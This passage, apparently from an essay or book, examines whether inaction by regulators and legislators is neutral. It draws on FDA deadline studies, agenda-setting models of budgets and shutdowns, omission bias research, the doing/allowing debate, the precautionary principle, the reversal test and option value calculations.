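*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the final stage of deliberation. This evidence matters because doubtful drugs take longer to review, so they would tend to be decided late even if nobody hurried.

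A further study, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021), avoids part of that problem by looking at dates unrelated to any particular drug. It found that regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that those drugs went on to have more reports of serious harm. A doubtful drug has no obvious reason to reach the end of its review just before Christmas, so the pattern seems much more likely to come from officials rushing to finish pending reviews.

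Deadlines may be worth having even if they cause some bad approvals. In *Cost–Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by getting drugs to patients sooner. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn at 56,000 years at most. The harm is easier to see because its victims can be identified, while patients who would have died waiting don't know that a faster review saved them. An agency could still improve on this by keeping the same average speed but giving a reviewer with a specific doubt another month.

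### The default outcome as a bargaining chip

Negotiators, like agencies, respond to what happens at a deadline, and the default outcome helps to decide who gets what. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) showed how, using a model of local budgets. One side, such as a school board, makes a single proposal, which voters can accept or reject but not amend. If they reject it, the law sets the budget.

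Suppose the board wants to spend 100 and the deciding voter wants 60. The voter prefers whichever budget is closer to 60. If a rejection means a budget of zero, which is 60 below what the voter wants, the voter will accept anything up to 120, so the board proposes 100 and gets it. If a rejection means a budget of 50, which is only 10 below, the voter will accept at most 70, so the board has to settle for 70.

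| Budget if voters reject | Voter accepts | Final budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 120 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 to 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 40 to 80 | 80 |
| 50 | 50 to 70 | 70 |
| 60 | Only 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 40 to 80 | 80 |

Up to 60, a higher fallback means lower spending, because it weakens the board's threat. Voters who insist that no money be spent without their consent can therefore end up with a bigger budget than voters who give the board 50 automatically. In the last row, the voter wants a cut, but the board never proposes one, so the budget stays at 80.

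Romer and Rosenthal applied this to zero-base budgeting, a reform then popular in Washington that was meant to cut waste by making agencies justify every federal programme from scratch every few years. They argued that the reform could strengthen the agencies whenever Congress was unwilling to let a programme lapse, because the alternative to the agency's proposal would be no programme at all.

Oregon later provided a good test. Its school districts could raise an amount based on their 1916 levy plus 6% a year without asking voters. In many districts this was very little, so a rejected budget could close the schools. In 1987 the state introduced a "safety net" that let districts keep spending at least as much as the previous year if voters rejected the budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited the boards' ability to win approval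 for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. Two of the three had devised the model, but the state chose the policy change, which moved the fallback in the direction needed to test the model.

If Congress and the president do not agree on funding in time, the default in the US federal government is a shutdown. Agencies without money must send staff home, except those doing work such as protecting life and property. Congress never voted for this default as such. It dates from 1980, when Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti concluded that an old law, the Antideficiency Act, required agencies to stop work during funding gaps. For decades before that, they had mostly carried on.

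The longest shutdown began in October 2025 and lasted 43 days, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Congress Could End Government Shutdown Drama Once and For All*. Senate Democrats had refused to pass a funding bill unless it extended subsidies for health insurance. They relented in return for the promise of a vote on the subsidies. Funding is due to run out again on 11 December 2026, and another lapse would be the third this year, according to Trapnell (2026) in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. The White House has sent Congress a list of items it wants in any temporary bill, including money for missile defence, and such requests are more likely to pass in a bill that legislators are afraid to reject.

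Romer and Rosenthal's model explains why a feared fallback attracts demands like these, but not the shutdown itself, because the model's proposer knows exactly what the other side will accept and is never rejected. Congress also has several parties who can make proposals, and each may believe voters will blame the other. A shutdown is most likely when both sides think it will hurt their opponents more.

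One remedy is to make the fallback milder. *The Prevent Government Shutdowns Act of 2025* (Office of Senator Lankford, 2025) would spare the public by automatically continuing funding at the previous year's level after a lapse, in 14-day periods, until Congress passed a budget. To make the stall unpleasant for members of Congress, who can end it, the bill would limit their official travel and what business could reach the floor in the meantime.

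In *Portman Proposal for Automatic Continuing Resolution Not a Good Solution*, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities objected to an earlier version because a freeze helps those who want a smaller government. It also pointed out that new needs would go unmet, such as extra money for the 2020 census.

The model supports the objection. Suppose a majority wants to spend 60 and needs the consent of a party that wants 40. If the fallback is zero, that party will accept anything up to 80, and the majority gets its 60. If last year's budget of 50 continues automatically, the party will accept no increase, and the budget stays at 50. Inflation then reduces the budget's real value every year. Automatic continuation would lead to fewer crises but might also lead to fewer new budgets. Restrictions on travel seem to give the party little incentive to agree to a new budget, since it is getting most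 of what it wants from the freeze.

No fallback for a missed budget agreement is neutral between the two sides. A shutdown helps the side that minds it less, and continuing last year's budget helps the side that is happier with that budget. The argument for continuation is that a shutdown harms federal employees and people who depend on public services, who are not parties to the dispute.

### Asking a judge to end the silence

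If the law does not specify the effect of silence, a person who is waiting may be able to ask a court to order a decision. American judges first consider the kind of inaction. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs for a purpose it had never approved. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. An agency cannot pursue every violation, it is usually better placed than a judge to choose among them, and it coerces nobody when it declines to act. Congress can override the presumption by telling an agency when it must enforce.

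The presumption is convenient for agencies and hard on the people the law was meant to protect. A company that an agency punishes can go to court, but the people a company harms usually can't if the agency takes no action against the company.

If an agency has failed to carry out a specific duty to decide, however, the Administrative Procedure Act lets judges compel action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". That kind of duty was missing in *Norton*, the Utah wilderness case. In 1984 a federal appeals court gathered the tests for unreasonable delay, now known as the *TRAC factors*, in a case that the Telecommunications Research and Action Center, a consumer group, had brought against the Federal Communications Commission. The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason", and a timetable set by Congress may supply that rule. Delay is less tolerable when health is at stake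 than when only money is. The judge should consider who suffers from the delay and what other work the agency would have to put aside. A delay can be unreasonable even if the agency did not act in bad faith.

These factors give judges wide discretion not to act. In the TRAC case, the Commission had left the question of refunds to telephone customers open for years. The court accepted the Commission's assurance that it was now moving and told it to report on its progress, but did not order a decision. The concern about other work is serious, because an order that moves one applicant to the front of a queue moves everyone else back. Judges can therefore do little when an agency is slow with everyone because it has too few staff.

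Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a complainant must call on an EU institution to act before suing it for failing to do so, and can sue only if the institution has not "defined its position" within two months. Governments and EU institutions can use this procedure widely, but a private person can generally use it only if the institution owed that person a decision. A clear refusal counts as defining its position, which ends the case about the institution's silence. The complainant then has to bring a different action against the refusal.

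A complainant who wins may still have to wait. Sweden won its case over the endocrine-disruptor criteria in December 2015, but the Commission did not adopt them for biocidal products until September 2017, almost four years after the original deadline.

Under all these rules, a court that orders a decision normally leaves the official to choose what to decide. The official has the expertise and the legal power, and the judge has usually heard evidence only about the delay. An order to say yes would make the lawsuit a form of tacit approval, in which whoever sued first would win without anyone having examined the request.

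A person who obtains an order to decide can gain little from it, as a dispute over the insecticide chlorpyrifos shows. In 2007 two environmental groups petitioned the US Environmental Protection Agency to ban the chemical on food crops. Eight years later the agency had still not given a final answer, and a federal appeals court called the delay "egregious" and set a deadline, which it later extended to March 2017. By then the agency's staff had proposed ending the chemical's use on food, but a new administration had taken office, and the agency met the deadline by denying the petition.

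The groups had won their case, but the decision went against them. The refusal came with reasons, however, which they could now challenge in court. In 2021 the same appeals court found that the agency had not shown the chemical to be safe at the permitted levels, and ordered it to revoke or change those levels. The judges reached the question the groups had asked fourteen years after the petition, and for ten of those years they had no final answer to review.

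## Whether doing nothing is neutral

While the Environmental Protection Agency left the chlorpyrifos petition unanswered, farmers could go on spraying the insecticide on food crops. An official who wanted to defend the delay might say that doing nothing was the safe course until the evidence was clearer. People seldom spell out the reasoning behind this, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Doing nothing leaves things as they are.
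2. Harm that someone allows counts for less than harm that someone does.
3. Waiting keeps the choice open.
4. Someone will take the choice later.

Whether the choice stays open, and whether anyone returns to it, depends on the particular delay and what is lost by waiting. The other two premises would make inaction look fairly safe even if nobody returned to the choice.

### When the rule stays and the world changes

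In July 2009 the US federal minimum wage rose to $7.25 an hour, the last step of an increase Congress had passed two years earlier. Sixteen years later Congress had not changed the rate, but consumer prices had risen by half, so an hour's pay at the minimum wage bought a third less. Few members of Congress would have voted openly for a cut of that size, but leaving the rate unchanged had the same effect on what workers could buy.

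*Drift* is a change in what a rule does because the world changes and the rule does not. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, used drift to challenge a consensus that few welfare states had fundamentally changed. He agreed that most American programmes had resisted cuts, but argued that they protected people less and less completely because society had changed and the programmes had not. This was partly inadvertent and partly a strategy of opponents who could not repeal a popular programme but could block the changes it needed.

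*Layering and Drift* (Farrell, 2005) explains that abolishing a large programme is extremely difficult in American politics because there are so many veto points. But an update has to get past the same veto points, so the rules that protect a programme from repeal also expose it to drift.

Drift can also expand a policy. Congress designed the alternative minimum tax to stop wealthy households from escaping income tax, but for decades did not index its thresholds to inflation. More and more middle-class families came within reach of the tax, and Congress kept passing temporary fixes until it permanently indexed the thresholds in 2013.

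"Leaving things as they are" can mean keeping the text of a rule, its effect, or the situation of the people it covers. Inaction guarantees only that the text stays the same. When Congress left the minimum wage unchanged, inflation reduced its purchasing power. Congress made no change of its own, but that is no reason to expect the outcome to be harmless.

### Issues that never come up

Sometimes things stay as they are because someone prefers them that way. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised colleagues who studied power only by looking at who won open disputes. They argued that people also use power to confine public debate to safe issues. They imagined a professor who decides to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing there. He may fear looking disloyal, expect no one to support him,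 or think that the procedure would block his proposal anyway. The minutes would show no dispute, although the policy's supporters had got what they wanted.

Crenson's research on air pollution took up this idea. East Chicago and Gary were neighbouring steel towns with similarly dirty air, but East Chicago adopted controls in 1949 and Gary only in 1962. Crenson argued that Gary acted later because it depended on one company, U.S. Steel, whose reputation for power discouraged people from raising the issue even though the company hardly took part in the debate.

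Another possible explanation is that people who depend on a single employer really prefer secure jobs to cleaner air, and a comparison of two towns cannot rule that out. Either way, Gary's council was not neutral when it left pollution alone, because residents breathed the smoke while the company avoided the expense of reducing it.

### What experience of the status quo is worth

A defender of inaction can reply that people know how the existing arrangement fails and have learned to work around its faults, while a new rule may fail in ways nobody has thought of. This is a good reason to test a large reform on a small scale first, and to keep what exists when the alternatives look no better.

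The reply is weaker when conditions have changed. In 2009 nobody had any experience of a $7.25 minimum wage at 2025 prices.

People may also mistake familiarity for evidence. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite a study in which California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those used to very reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In that second group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. Some customers may have adapted to the service they had, for instance by buying a generator. But because each group favoured what it already had, neither group's preference is much help in deciding which service is better.

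### Doing harm and allowing it

Even if doing nothing lets harm happen, many people would say that this is less bad than causing the harm. The philosopher Philippa Foot illustrated the difference with two cases in which a driver is hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide. In the first, she passes one person who will die unless she stops. In the second, she can reach the five only by driving over one person on the path. Most people think she may drive past the one person but not over them, although one person dies and five live in both cases.

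Philosophers call the principle behind this the *doctrine of doing and allowing*, which holds that the moral reasons against doing harm are stronger than those against allowing an equal harm. James Rachels challenged it in 1975 with another pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Rachels thought Jones behaved no better than Smith, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. The conclusion is too broad, because a factor can matter in some cases and not in others. Jones shares Smith's motive and could save the boy with no effort, while Foot's driver has a very good reason not to stop.

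One defence of the doctrine starts from the limits of human attention. Nobody can keep track of every harm that might follow from what they do or fail to do, so Woollard argues in *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement* that people must respond to the harms that are easy for them to become aware of. In later work, which Unruh (2020) draws on in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Woollard also argues that a person's body would hardly be her own if others could freely injure it or if she always had to use it to help anyone in need.

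Under both defences, harm that someone allows still counts. The doctrine does not excuse a passer-by who lets a child drown to keep his shoes dry, because the harm he would do by helping is trivial. It therefore favours inaction by an official only when acting would itself do serious harm.

### A vaccine that sometimes kills

Psychologists have measured how much extra harm people will allow to avoid causing any. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked participants to imagine a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it completely but can itself be fatal. Participants marked the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own one-year-old, or support a law requiring vaccination for all. Anyone who only wanted to minimise deaths would accept up to 9 in 10,000.

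| What the participants learned about the vaccine | Highest acceptable rate, own child | Highest acceptable rate, law |
|---|---|---|
| Its side effects can kill | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Its side effects can kill only a small group, and no test for membership is available | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| The same, with a chemical in the body as the cause | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| It has no side effects but sometimes fails to prevent the flu | 7.1 | 6.8 |

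Participants in Ritov and Baron's study would, on average, refuse a vaccine that killed 6 children to save 10. They accepted more deaths from flu that the vaccine failed to prevent, though a child who dies of flu is no better off than one who dies of side effects. Ritov and Baron call this *omission bias*, a tendency to prefer harmful omissions to less harmful acts. Participants were also more reluctant to vaccinate when told that a risk group existed, although the overall risk was the same and nobody could find out which children were in the group. Ritov and Baron suggest that people put off acting when they notice that information is missing, even if they cannot get it.

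The table is based on only 20 people, and the researchers' own accounts differ on how common the bias was. The 1990 paper describes most participants as unbiased. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that most participants in the same kind of experiment answered well below 9, and that the reluctant ones accepted about 5 on average.

Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, argued that the earlier questions had made people look more opposed to vaccines than they were. In their survey of students and other adults, a clear majority chose to vaccinate when the vaccine was as risky as the disease. People's choices seemed to depend on the regret they expected to feel, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 with new data that again showed omission bias, but they accepted that individuals differ a lot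 and some have the opposite bias.

A 2022 meta-analysis of 21 samples by Siu Kit Yeung and colleagues found a moderate omission bias, a little under half a standard deviation, with a wide margin of error and some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger when people judged or blamed someone else than when they made a decision themselves. So the finding has held up, but it better supports claims about how people judge inaction than about how often they choose it.

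Evidence from real decisions is thinner. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues sent surveys to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Parents who showed omission bias were more likely to resist the vaccine. But they may have resisted it first and found reasons afterwards, and readers of such a magazine are not typical parents.

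### Is the bias always a mistake?

Ritov and Baron accept that people usually have good reason to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. Someone who causes harm tends to have known more, intended more and made more effort than someone who let it happen. But they object to applying the same habit when the chooser knows the consequences of both options. If the choice is between killing five people and letting ten die, all drawn at random from the same population, everyone in that population would prefer the first option because it halves their own risk of dying. Ritov and Baron dismiss a decision maker's fear of regret as a kind of selfishness, since other people are the ones who die.

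This works well for a parent, because the same child faces both risks. If the vaccine kills 5 in 10,000 and the flu kills 10, a parent who refuses doubles the child's risk of death to avoid causing it. It works less well for Foot's driver, because nobody drew the person on the path at random, and that person has nothing to gain from the rescue. Compulsory vaccination falls in between, because it improves every child's chances in advance but will kill some children who would have survived the flu.

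A parent may also doubt the numbers. In the experiment the death rates were given as facts, but in life they come from officials and companies the parent may not trust. Reluctance then reflects a different estimate of the risk, and better evidence might change it.

Companies can have good financial reasons to prefer omissions. American courts held manufacturers liable for injuries from the vaccines they sold but not for failing to make a vaccine. In 1987 the only American maker of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough was setting aside 70% of the vaccine's price for lawsuits. Such a firm could reasonably decide to stop making a vaccine that saved many more children than it hurt.

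### Can a government merely allow harm?

In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that the distinction between acts and omissions breaks down for governments. We don't hold individuals responsible for every harm they could prevent, partly because they have their own lives to lead, but this reason doesn't apply to a government. A government is also always choosing among possible policies, whether it permits something or forbids it. Sunstein and Vermeule cited studies suggesting that each execution deters many murders, including one that estimated about eighteen. If that is right, they argued, a state that refuses to execute murderers is choosing a policy under which more innocent people die, and it cannot excuse itself by saying that private criminals do the killing.

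Carol Steiker replied the same year in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required*. She accepted that governments have special duties, but denied that this makes failing to deter a murder equivalent to executing someone. She argued that an execution is a purposeful killing and, if unjustified, also an injustice that only the state can commit. She added that Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning would require a state to use other brutal punishments if they deterred enough crime.

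In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies could not show whether the death penalty reduces murders, increases them or has no effect. This finding weakened Sunstein and Vermeule's factual premise but did not refute their moral argument, which they had made conditional on the evidence.

Steiker is more convincing about executions, but her reply does much less to excuse ordinary regulatory silence. An agency does not purposely kill anyone by banning an insecticide or by failing to ban it, so the special wrong she identifies is absent either way. Only the point about limited attention still applies to agencies, and it is also a reason for the Supreme Court's reluctance to review decisions not to enforce the law. Limited attention excuses an agency for neglecting a problem it never heard of, and partly for one it ranked below more urgent work, but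 it is a poor excuse for neglecting one that people have petitioned it about for years.

### Precaution in every direction

If governments are responsible for the harm they allow as well as the harm they do, a rule of avoiding serious risks should apply to both. The best-known rule of this kind is the *precautionary principle*, which comes in several versions. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious damage. This version is an argument against inaction. Stronger versions forbid an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

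In *Laws of Fear* (2005) and earlier articles, Sunstein argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including inaction. They rule out any course that creates a serious risk, and he argued that every course does. A ban on genetically modified crops avoids one set of risks but may leave people hungrier. Closing nuclear plants may mean burning more coal. A slow drug regulator protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice only some risks, and one of his explanations was that they see the present state of nature as harmless.

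In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that a usable version of the principle must specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution should follow. The version that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. If several precautions pass this test, regulators should choose the least costly.

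Suppose the rule is to prevent any harm that could kill thousands, if there is reasonable scientific evidence of that harm. Applied to climate change, the rule supports cutting emissions. It allows a moderate carbon tax, despite the costs, unless there is reasonable evidence that the tax itself could kill thousands. Now suppose a government wants to ban an insecticide to protect wildlife and people, in a country where spraying it indoors keeps malaria down. There may be good evidence that a complete ban could kill thousands, in which case the rule forbids it, though it might allow a ban on farm use alone.

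Steel's consistency rule answers the objection that the precautionary principle must forbid every option. Applying the rule still takes judgement, because the result depends on how much harm and how much evidence it requires, and people who disagree about the policy will probably disagree about those thresholds too. Acting and waiting may both meet the thresholds, in which case regulators have to change them or compare the two harms directly. But Steel's version applies the same test to the risks of delay and the risks of action, so it gives no automatic advantage to doing nothing.

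### The paralysis argument

Sunstein argued that the precautionary principle forbids every course of action. In *The Paralysis Argument*, William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen (2019) make a related charge against the doctrine of doing and allowing, which they argue leaves only one course open, to do almost nothing. They intend this as a *reductio*, an argument that a view must be wrong because it leads to an absurd conclusion.

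A woman who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other people on the road. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. Different people are then born, and they affect others and change later conceptions. Over the centuries, some of these people will cause fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened, and others will save lives. Some accidents will also never happen, because the drivers who would have caused them were never born.

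To show how these effects might be weighed, MacAskill and Mogensen describe a box of enchanted dice. Anyone who shakes it gets a dollar, but roughly half the time a stranger dies, and otherwise a stranger's life is saved. People who believe in constraints against harming should refuse to shake it, because for them the chance of saving someone does not make up for the chance of killing someone. This requires the further principle that reasons against harming outweigh reasons to provide equal benefits.

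If the woman stays at home, other accidents and rescues will happen, and she has no reason to expect more or fewer of them. But she will have allowed them rather than caused them. To use invented numbers, suppose the distant future holds 100 deaths and 100 rescues whatever she does, though who dies and who is rescued depends on her choice. Let a death she causes count −2, a death she allows −1 and a rescue +1 either way. Driving scores −200 + 100 = −100, and staying at home scores −100 + 100 = 0. The groceries are worth far too little to make up the difference. The same reasoning applies to nearly everything else she might do, so she should try to do as little as possible.

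One objection is that nobody is answerable for effects they could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no sensible line between foreseeable and unforeseeable effects could matter that much morally. For instance, the line cannot be a fixed probability below which every risk may be ignored, because a chance too small to matter when one life is at stake may matter a great deal when a million are. Unruh replies instead that the woman can foresee that there will be deaths, though not whose. Another objection is that she is not answerable for harm that comes about through other people's free choices. But selling weapons to a murderous dictator is wrong even though someone else does the shooting.

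MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to avoid this conclusion by changing what the woman does. If she works to prevent human extinction, the expected benefit is also in the distant future and may be large enough to outweigh the harm. But nearly everything she does must then serve that purpose. A forum post, *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, objects that this solution fails, because whoever makes a long future more likely also causes all the harms that people in it will suffer, and the argument's own weights count those harms double. The post also suggests that the good an ordinary act leads to may far exceed the bad. That would not justify the drive to the supermarket in the sum above, because staying at home would let just as much good happen.

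Unruh's own answer is more convincing because it explains what is different about the trip to the supermarket. She compares three cases on a motorway bridge. In the first, Ann puts a rock on the rail, where it is likely to fall on the traffic. In the second, a rock is already there and Ann leaves it. In the third, Ann replaces the rock with an identical one that is just as likely to fall, but at a different moment. If the new rock kills someone, Ann has done harm, but she has not raised the risk for any driver. Unruh argues that everyday acts are like swapping the rocks. For any future person, the trip to the supermarket is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one.

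*The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh 2023) defends the view that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act raises nobody's risk beforehand. On this view, the deaths count −1 in the sum whether the woman drives or stays at home, so her choice depends only on the value of the groceries.

MacAskill and Mogensen anticipated this kind of reply with the case of a town that considers buying a self-driving ambulance. The ambulance will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save more patients on board. Buying it improves everybody's chances of survival in advance, yet seems wrong. Unruh answers that the constraint applies to each kind of harm separately, so better odds of surviving an accident do not cancel the added risk of being run over.

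This depends on how finely we sort harms. If "death on the road" is a single kind of harm, the ambulance lowers the risk of it and the constraint does not apply. Unruh's sorting is also awkward for vaccines. Death from side effects and death from flu would presumably be different kinds of harm, so the constraint would count against vaccinating, though the benefit to the child might still outweigh the constraint. Even so, her main point explains why groceries differ from rocks on bridges without giving up the distinction between doing and allowing.

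If she is right, an official can give extra weight to the harm an action would do only if the action exposes someone to a risk they did not already face. A vague worry that any decision might have bad consequences is no reason to prefer silence, because silence might have them too. D'Alessandro similarly argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI system that had to avoid ever causing harm might not be able to do anything.

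### Asking the question in reverse

A person who favours leaving things alone can check whether the reason is a real advantage or only habit. Bostrom and Ord propose a test for *status quo bias*, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Their main example is a safe technology for raising human intelligence, which many people expect would make the world worse. Bostrom and Ord ask whether lowering everyone's intelligence would make the world better. Someone who rejects both changes implies that the present level is about the best possible. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal test*, they explain that only a tiny part of a wide range can be a best point, so anyone who thinks we are already at one should give a reason.

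The minimum wage is a good test case. Someone who opposes raising it from $7.25 to $10.90 can ask whether they would vote to cut it by a third. If not, they need to explain why $7.25 was right in 2009 and still right in 2025, when it bought a third less. Someone who thinks minimum wages destroy jobs can pass this test easily, because they would welcome the cut, but it is harder for someone who argues only that Congress should leave things as they are.

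Someone could meet the challenge by showing that evolution tuned a human trait, that engineers set a speed limit after years of crash data, or that moving in either direction would do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord add a second test to separate the disadvantages of making a change from the merits of the result. In their scenario, a poison in the water is about to damage everyone's brains slightly, and a permanent therapy would raise intelligence just enough to make up for it. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so doing nothing will make people cleverer than they ever were. Anyone who would not intervene to stop this has little reason to think the original level of intelligence was best.

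The reversal test suits quantities that can go up or down, such as a wage, a budget or a speed limit. Many overdue decisions have no opposite. For example, an agency can license a drug or refuse to, but it makes no sense to ask whether it should "un-license" a drug that nobody sells. Bostrom and Ord also set aside moral constraints, so the test cannot settle whether a state may kill one person to save eighteen.

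It may also miss people who are attached to inaction rather than to the status quo. The two usually go together, but Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, separated them by describing cases in which people had to act to keep things as they were. Participants tended to let things change. Later experiments, which Baron and Ritov review, found some attachment to the status quo as well. A legislator who lets the minimum wage lose a third of its value may simply not want to be the one who changes the number, without being attached to its present level.

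## When waiting is worth its cost

A legislator who does not want to change the minimum wage can also argue that leaving it alone this year does not stop anyone from raising it next year. This defence combines the last two premises of the argument for doing nothing, that waiting keeps the choice open and that someone will make it later. The first premise can be a very good reason to wait, and economists have worked out when it is, but they usually assume the second in their models.

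### The value of knowing first

Suppose a town can build a bypass through an old wood. If traffic grows as planners hope, the road will bring a net benefit of £100 million. If traffic does not grow, the town will have destroyed the wood for a road few people use, a net loss of £80 million. Both outcomes are equally likely, so building now is worth 100/2 − 80/2 = £10 million on average.

A year of traffic counts would settle whether the road is worth building, but the delay would lose the town 10, mostly through longer journeys. Half the time the town would learn that the road is worth building and gain 100. Otherwise it would drop the plan and gain nothing. The average gain is 50, or 40 after subtracting the loss from the delay, which is much better than building at once.

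*Option value* is what the town gains by keeping its choice open until it knows more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea for land that development would change permanently. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain benefit with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk.

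Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in a form that fits the bypass:

option value = E[max(build, don't build)] − max(E[build], E[don't build])

E means the average over both traffic outcomes. The first term is the average result if the town learns the answer before choosing, which is 50. The second is the best average result it can get by choosing without learning the answer, which is 10. The option value is the difference, 40, and the delay costs only 10. Option value is never negative, because the town can always ignore what it learns, but the cost of the delay may exceed the option value.

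The case for waiting also depends on the road being hard to undo. If the town could remove it and restore the wood for a total loss of 20 instead of 80, building first would be worth (100 − 20)/2 = 40, the same as waiting.

Few researchers have measured option value in real decisions, and their results differ. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. In another study, researchers asked 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. To commit immediately instead of taking a year to learn more, people wanted compensation equal to over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. However, the sample was small and the choice was hypothetical.

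### Will anyone decide next year?

Waiting is worth 40 only if the council votes once the traffic counts are in. Let *r* be the probability that it does, and suppose the road is not built without a vote. The delay costs the town 10 either way, so waiting is worth 50*r* − 10. Building now is worth 10, so waiting is better only if *r* is above 0.4. If *r* is below 0.2, even abandoning the road today would be better than waiting.

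Deferring a decision has no option value if nobody will be able to make it later, yet all the drawbacks of waiting remain. The Federal Election Commission came close to this during its long stall, when its staff kept preparing recommendations that nobody could vote on.

The probability *r* can fall below 0.4 even when each body involved is likely to act. If three bodies must each act after the counts come in, and each has an independent 70% chance of doing so, *r* is only 0.7³, or 34%. A council's record is a useful guide to *r*. If it has postponed ten projects to await studies and later voted on three of them, 0.3 is a much better estimate than 1.

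The default outcome also matters. If the road goes ahead after a year unless the council stops it, silence leaves the town with the original gamble, worth 10 on average. Waiting is then worth 50*r* + 10(1 − *r*) − 10, or 40*r*, which beats building now if *r* is above 0.25. The threshold is lower because the town still has a chance of the 100 if the council never votes. For a project that was a bad bet on average, building would be the more dangerous default.

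It can be worth paying to make a later decision more likely. At *r* = 0.3, waiting is worth 5 and building now is worth 10 on average, so the town should build now. If setting a date for the vote and naming someone to call it raised *r* to 0.9, waiting would be worth 35. The town could then spend up to 25 on those arrangements and be no worse off than if it built now.

### When a year buys less

Traffic counts may also be wrong. Suppose they give the right answer with probability *a*, whichever way traffic is going, and the council always votes. The counts favour the road half the time, and building is then worth 100*a* − 80(1 − *a*). After the cost of the delay, waiting is worth 90*a* − 50, provided the counts are good enough to change the council's mind. Waiting beats building now only if the counts are right more than two-thirds of the time. If they are right 80% of the time, waiting is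 worth 22 when the council is certain to vote, and it matches building now when the chance of a vote is 62.5%.

If no information arrives at all, the town faces the same gamble a year later and has lost 10. This can happen even while research is under way, if the findings would not change the decision. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed knowledge arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. Traffic counts fit that assumption, but people learn many of the effects of a new machine or medicine only by using it. A small trial that the organisers can stop may then be better than waiting or going ahead in full.

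Waiting can also reduce the benefit of acting. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* warns that this often happens gradually, and that sometimes the opportunity is lost altogether. Suppose the road's possible benefit falls by 30% a year because businesses are moving to a better-connected town. After one year it is 70, and waiting is worth 70/2 − 10 = 25, still better than building now. If the council takes a second year to vote, the benefit falls to 49 and the delay costs 20, so waiting is worth only 49/2 − 20 = 4.5, which is worse than building now.

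Delay may itself do permanent damage. Suppose lorries must cross a medieval bridge until the bypass opens, with a one in five chance each year of destroying it, a loss of 150. One more year of that risk costs 30 on average, so waiting is worth 10, the same as building now, and if the bridge were more valuable, the town should build.

Climate policy has the same structure. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it cannot recover, but meanwhile the planet warms, and that may be irreversible too. The OECD therefore wants the calculation to include both. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that the prospect of better knowledge is a reason to cut use of a possibly toxic substance sooner only if people's attitudes to risk meet quite restrictive, though plausible, conditions. Expecting to know more later is therefore not enough, by itself, to justify either early action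 or delay.

### Control early or late

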